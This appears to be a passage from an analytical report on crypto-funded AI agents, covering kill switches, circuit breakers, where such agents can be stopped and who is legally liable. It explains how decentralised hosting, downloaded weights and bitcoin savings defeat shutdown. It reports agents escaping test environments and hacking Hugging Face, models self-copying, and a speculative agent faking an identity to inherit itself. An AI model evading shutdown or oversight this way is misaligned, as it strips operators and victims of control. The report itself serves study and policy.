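Marino and Juels also ask for guardrails, including spending limits, accounts that need several signatures, reversible transactions, and kill switches for contracts that agents create. Exchanges and wallet companies would get tools to recognise agents' transactions. Stablecoin issuers could demand proof of a person's approval, such as a fingerprint or face scan in a phone app, before an unusual payment goes through. Marino and Juels want research into how an agent might trick people into giving that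 approval.

Developers have already built several of these, including spending limits, though Marino and Juels point out that most guardrails have to be in place before the agent gets its money. Recognising agents is much harder, because their signatures look like anybody else's. The approval checks would also give stablecoin issuers more power over everybody's payments, including people who have never used an agent.

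### Unstoppable agents, and wallets that don't make agents autonomous

More than two dozen researchers wrote the IC3 survey, according to the University of Bern. Juels edited it with Giulia Fanti of Carnegie Mellon University, so the survey's warning does not independently support the position paper. Juels is also chief scientist at Chainlink Labs, which develops the kind of oracle that the survey recommends for several purposes.

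*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* introduces the term "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents" for agents that nobody can shut down. Somebody might deploy one on purpose, or an agent built to provide a service might escape its restrictions. The survey cites a report of models copying themselves on a local machine but finds no case of a model fully replicating onto outside infrastructure.

The same survey lists the belief that a wallet makes an agent autonomous among its "misconceptions and half-truths". It separates three properties that people run together:

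- Intelligence autonomy is the ability to act on what the agent perceives and learns, instead of following fixed rules.
- Execution autonomy is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown.
- Automation is the ability to make transactions without a person's approval.

A wallet provides only automation, and a bank could provide that too.

The warning and the correction are compatible because an agent needs several things at once:

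agent keeps running = model works AND host works AND network works AND money lasts

A wallet helps only with the last condition. If the hosting company closes the account, an agent with $1 million stops as quickly as one with $10. The warning is about an agent that has a substitute ready for every item on the right-hand side. A wallet could help pay for the substitutes, but someone still has to build the software that switches between them.

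The survey suggests spending caps and circuit breakers as protection. A circuit breaker suspends an agent's permissions when it spends unusually fast or departs from its declared behaviour, much as stock exchanges halt trading during a crash. Suppose the breaker trips at $50 a day. A thief who tries to empty a $10,000 wallet at once gets at most $50, but one who takes $45 a day doesn't trip it and has $315 after a week. The slow drains that got past Ghosh's guard worked similarly.

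Circuit breakers therefore suit owners who want protection from their own agents. Someone who wants an unstoppable agent will leave the breaker out, or give the agent the power to reset it. According to the survey, how to detect and shut down such agents on decentralised infrastructure is an open research question.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objects to the goal of making agents autonomous. In February 2026 a developer called Sigil announced an agent that could supposedly earn its own living and improve itself. Buterin replied that lengthening the "feedback distance" between humans and AIs is bad for the world, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026). He expects such agents to produce worthless content today and to raise the risk of an irreversible disaster once AI is powerful enough. This objection to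 building them applies even if the present ones are easy to stop.

### Where somebody can stop an agent

Hu and Rong call a system's resistance to interference its "infrastructural hardness". By their account, an agent on an ordinary cloud service has little of it however clever the agent is, and the same agent has much more if it runs in an enclave on decentralised computing such as Phala's network. The table applies this comparison to the main points at which somebody can intervene:

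| Stopping point | Who can act | On decentralised computing |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | Model provider, sometimes on a government's orders | Still works if the agent calls a company's model; lost if it runs downloaded weights |
| Hosting | Cloud company or owner of the machine | Much weaker, because another machine can take over |
| Network endpoints | Companies that run blockchain nodes, websites and social media | Partly works; nodes are easier to replace than an audience |
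| Token freezes | Issuers such as Circle and Tether | Still work, but don't reach ether or bitcoin |
| Pause functions | The contract's administrator | Still work, if the contract has one |
| Exchanges | The exchange, sometimes on a government's orders | Still work if the agent needs ordinary money |

Cutting off model access is the quickest way to stop many agents at once. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, recounts how the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access to Fable 5 returned only on 1 July. An agent that depended on Fable 5 could have stopped working for more than two weeks, but it could have switched to a different model if its operator had set up a second provider.

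*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, says that stopping people from running a model could become effectively impossible once its weights are public, if the model fits on a cluster that nobody monitors.

Decentralised computing makes the biggest difference in hosting. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down AI in data centres is relatively straightforward, but probably no one could shut down a system that had spread across personal computers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) states that running models at scale still takes specialised hardware, typically in centralised clusters. That requirement is less reassuring for a single agent, which needs only one machine at a time.

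If an agent can restart on any of n hosts, and each host independently obeys an order to refuse it with probability c, then

chance that all of them refuse = cⁿ

If c is 90 percent, the chance is 90 percent for one host, 59 percent for five and 12 percent for 20. Real hosts aren't independent, because one law or change to the network's software could affect them all. The agent's key also has to reach the next host, so whoever controls the key management service may be able to stop the agent.

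There may also be fewer hosts than the networks advertise. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, reports that the computing network io.net lists 327,000 registered devices, but that only about 2,000 to 7,000 of them (0.6 to 2.1 percent) are active on a typical day. Many of the others are old registrations or fakes from a 2024 attack. The services around a blockchain can also be fragile. Wu gives the example of an outage at Amazon's cloud service in October 2025, which took Coinbase offline within minutes while Bitcoin and Ethereum kept running. An agent on the same cloud would have stopped too, even though its money was safe on the ledger.

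It is hard to stop an agent through the blockchain itself, though Hu and Rong overstate the difficulty when they write that a validator can't censor particular contracts without breaking the rules. On Ethereum, a transaction can get stuck if the parties assembling the next blocks refuse it. ForkLog describes a planned change, FOCIL, that would let several randomly chosen participants force transactions into a block. Buterin, who supports FOCIL, says that together with another planned change it would get nearly any transaction included within one or two blocks, even in a hostile environment. FOCIL would protect a rogue agent just as well as a dissident whose payments a government wants to block.

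Token freezes work wherever the agent runs, because the issuer changes an entry in the token's contract. They could matter a great deal, since agents mostly pay in stablecoins. But an agent could keep its savings in something else. Wu cites an experiment by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which promotes bitcoin. In it, 36 language models made monetary choices in 9,000 scenarios, choosing stablecoins for payments 53 percent of the time and bitcoin for long-term savings 79 percent. If agents behaved this way, stablecoin issuers could freeze their spending money but not their bitcoin savings.

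A pause function stops a contract for everyone, including honest users, and is available only if the developer included one. In 2016, a contract called The DAO had no usable pause function. Hu and Fangting note that stopping it took a disputed change to the whole Ethereum network. Few agents will do enough damage to justify such a change.

An exchange can refuse to turn an agent's cryptocurrency into dollars. This hinders an agent that has to pay a conventional supplier, such as a cloud company that takes only cards, but it has little effect on an agent that rents decentralised computing, because those networks accept tokens.

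For a typical ElizaOS agent on a rented server, nearly all of these points are available, and the operator can simply stop the program. If an agent uses an enclave, downloaded weights and decentralised hosting, the reliable points are its money and its contact with other people. Intervening there can leave the agent running but unable to do much.

The people an agent targets can also defend themselves without reaching the agent. Pseudonymity makes an attacker's operator hard to find, but the target can stop an attack without knowing who is behind it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez notes that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

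### When stopping does damage

Perez compares AI agents with older machines. Anyone may press the red button on an escalator, because stopping it is usually safe. But a chemical plant needs an orderly shutdown, because an abrupt stop can cause the accident the operators are trying to prevent.

An agent with a loan on Aave is more like the plant, because revoking its key while ETH is falling may end in liquidation. An orderly shutdown would first repay the debt or hand the loan to a person, then cancel any token approvals, and revoke the key last. In an attack, the operator should reverse that order, because every extra minute lets the thief take more. The operator needs to decide in advance which procedure fits which emergency.

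A stop command also needs protection from impostors. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. If that agent had been managing a loan, a competitor could have caused a liquidation with one message. An emergency stop should require a key or a login, as a payment does.

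In practice, people often fail to stop harmful AI. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents, and found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 that remained after screening. People usually lacked the technical means to stop agents, whereas in cases of fraud and false information they more often lacked the legal authority. The percentage probably overstates how often harmful AI goes unstopped, since people seldom report incidents that someone prevented early.

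### Agents that outlive their owners

An agent can lose its owner without anyone intending it. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting imagine agents that keep trading after their owners have died or lost their keys, or after the members of an organisation that owns them have stopped voting. They call these agents "feral". The work is speculative design and reports no actual cases.

Its centrepiece is an invented Ethereum standard dated 20 February 2035, under which every agent must have a human owner and a named heir. When a registry confirms the owner's death, the heir can claim the agent. If nobody does, the community votes on a new owner, and if the vote fails, the agent becomes common property. The idea extends a real proposal, ERC-7878, that lets people leave tokens to an heir.

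Hu and Fangting then attack their own rules, using language models to help with both the attacks and the defenses. Thieves could bribe the people who certify deaths and inherit from somebody who is still alive. An automatic transfer at death would also give an heir a motive for murder. Stricter checks would help, but they would bring back the registrars, notaries and courts that blockchains were designed to avoid. In the last round, the agent buys a false human identity and uses it to inherit itself. Since nobody can force developers to adopt the standard, those whose agents are most likely to cause trouble would ignore it.

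These are good objections to the invented standard. A session key that the owner has to renew, say every 90 days, avoids several of them, because nobody has to certify a death and faking one doesn't give anyone control of an agent. But if an owner spends four months in hospital and doesn't renew the key, the agent can no longer act and a loan it manages may be liquidated. The heirs would also need the main key to recover the money.

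Most current agents would not run for long after their owner died. The bank would cancel the card that pays for the server and the model, and the agent would stop with money still in its wallet. The scenario becomes realistic only if the agent pays its own bills. Even then, Hu and Fangting expect control to shift to outside services, with websites delisting the agent, stablecoin issuers freezing its funds and oracles refusing to serve it.

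### Who may be legally answerable

An agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue or fine it. Wu, who researches digital finance at the University of Cambridge, says that when a company deploys an agent, the company can be held responsible under existing rules. The unresolved case, in Wu's view, is an agent that an anonymous developer has deployed on decentralised infrastructure.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general rule about stopping AI systems. As Perez explains, the provider of a high-risk system must build in a way to halt it safely, and whoever deploys it must suspend it if there is reason to think it dangerous. The Act doesn't specify who else may order a stop, on what evidence, or when the system may restart. A personal trading agent probably isn't a high-risk system under the Act, so these duties may not apply to it. No American law specific to AI gives anyone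 the power to halt a running system. Perez examined 40 laws, frameworks and other instruments from around the world and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping.

In 2013 the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, FinCEN, classed people who exchange or administer cryptocurrency for others as money transmitters, but not people who merely use it. In 2019 it added services that hide where payments come from. Prosecutors in the United States and the Netherlands have since brought cases against developers of one such service, Tornado Cash. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that the argument depends more on whether somebody keeps a service running than on who first wrote its code. It is unclear who that would be for an agent that funds and runs its own services.

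Applied to agents, these arguments suggest the following, though only the first row is reasonably settled:

| Situation | Who might answer for the harm | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A company runs the agent for customers | The company | Proving what went wrong |
| A person runs an agent on a rented server | That person | Linking the wallet to a name |
| The agent runs in an enclave, and its developers approve new code | Perhaps the developers | Whether that power makes them operators |
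| The owner has died | Perhaps the owner's estate | The heirs may not know that the agent exists |
| An anonymous person deployed it, and nobody can update it | Perhaps nobody within reach | There is no one to give an order to |

Hu and Rong argue that the layers of technology leave no one responsible. The cable company doesn't know what its cables carry, the blockchain's validators process whatever is valid, and the owner of a machine can't see inside the enclave. This explains why none of them is to blame at first. The argument is less convincing once somebody has told the machine's owner that a particular enclave is running a fraud, because the owner can still unplug the machine. A law could require owners to act on such notices, as many countries already require websites to do.

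If the law holds people responsible for an agent because they can control it, developers have a reason to give up that control. A kill switch lets a team stop a fraud, but a court may treat a team that keeps one as the agent's operator. A team that destroys its keys may hope to avoid both the work of controlling the agent and the blame for what it does. Legislators could remove this incentive by holding people responsible for releasing an agent they knew nobody could stop.
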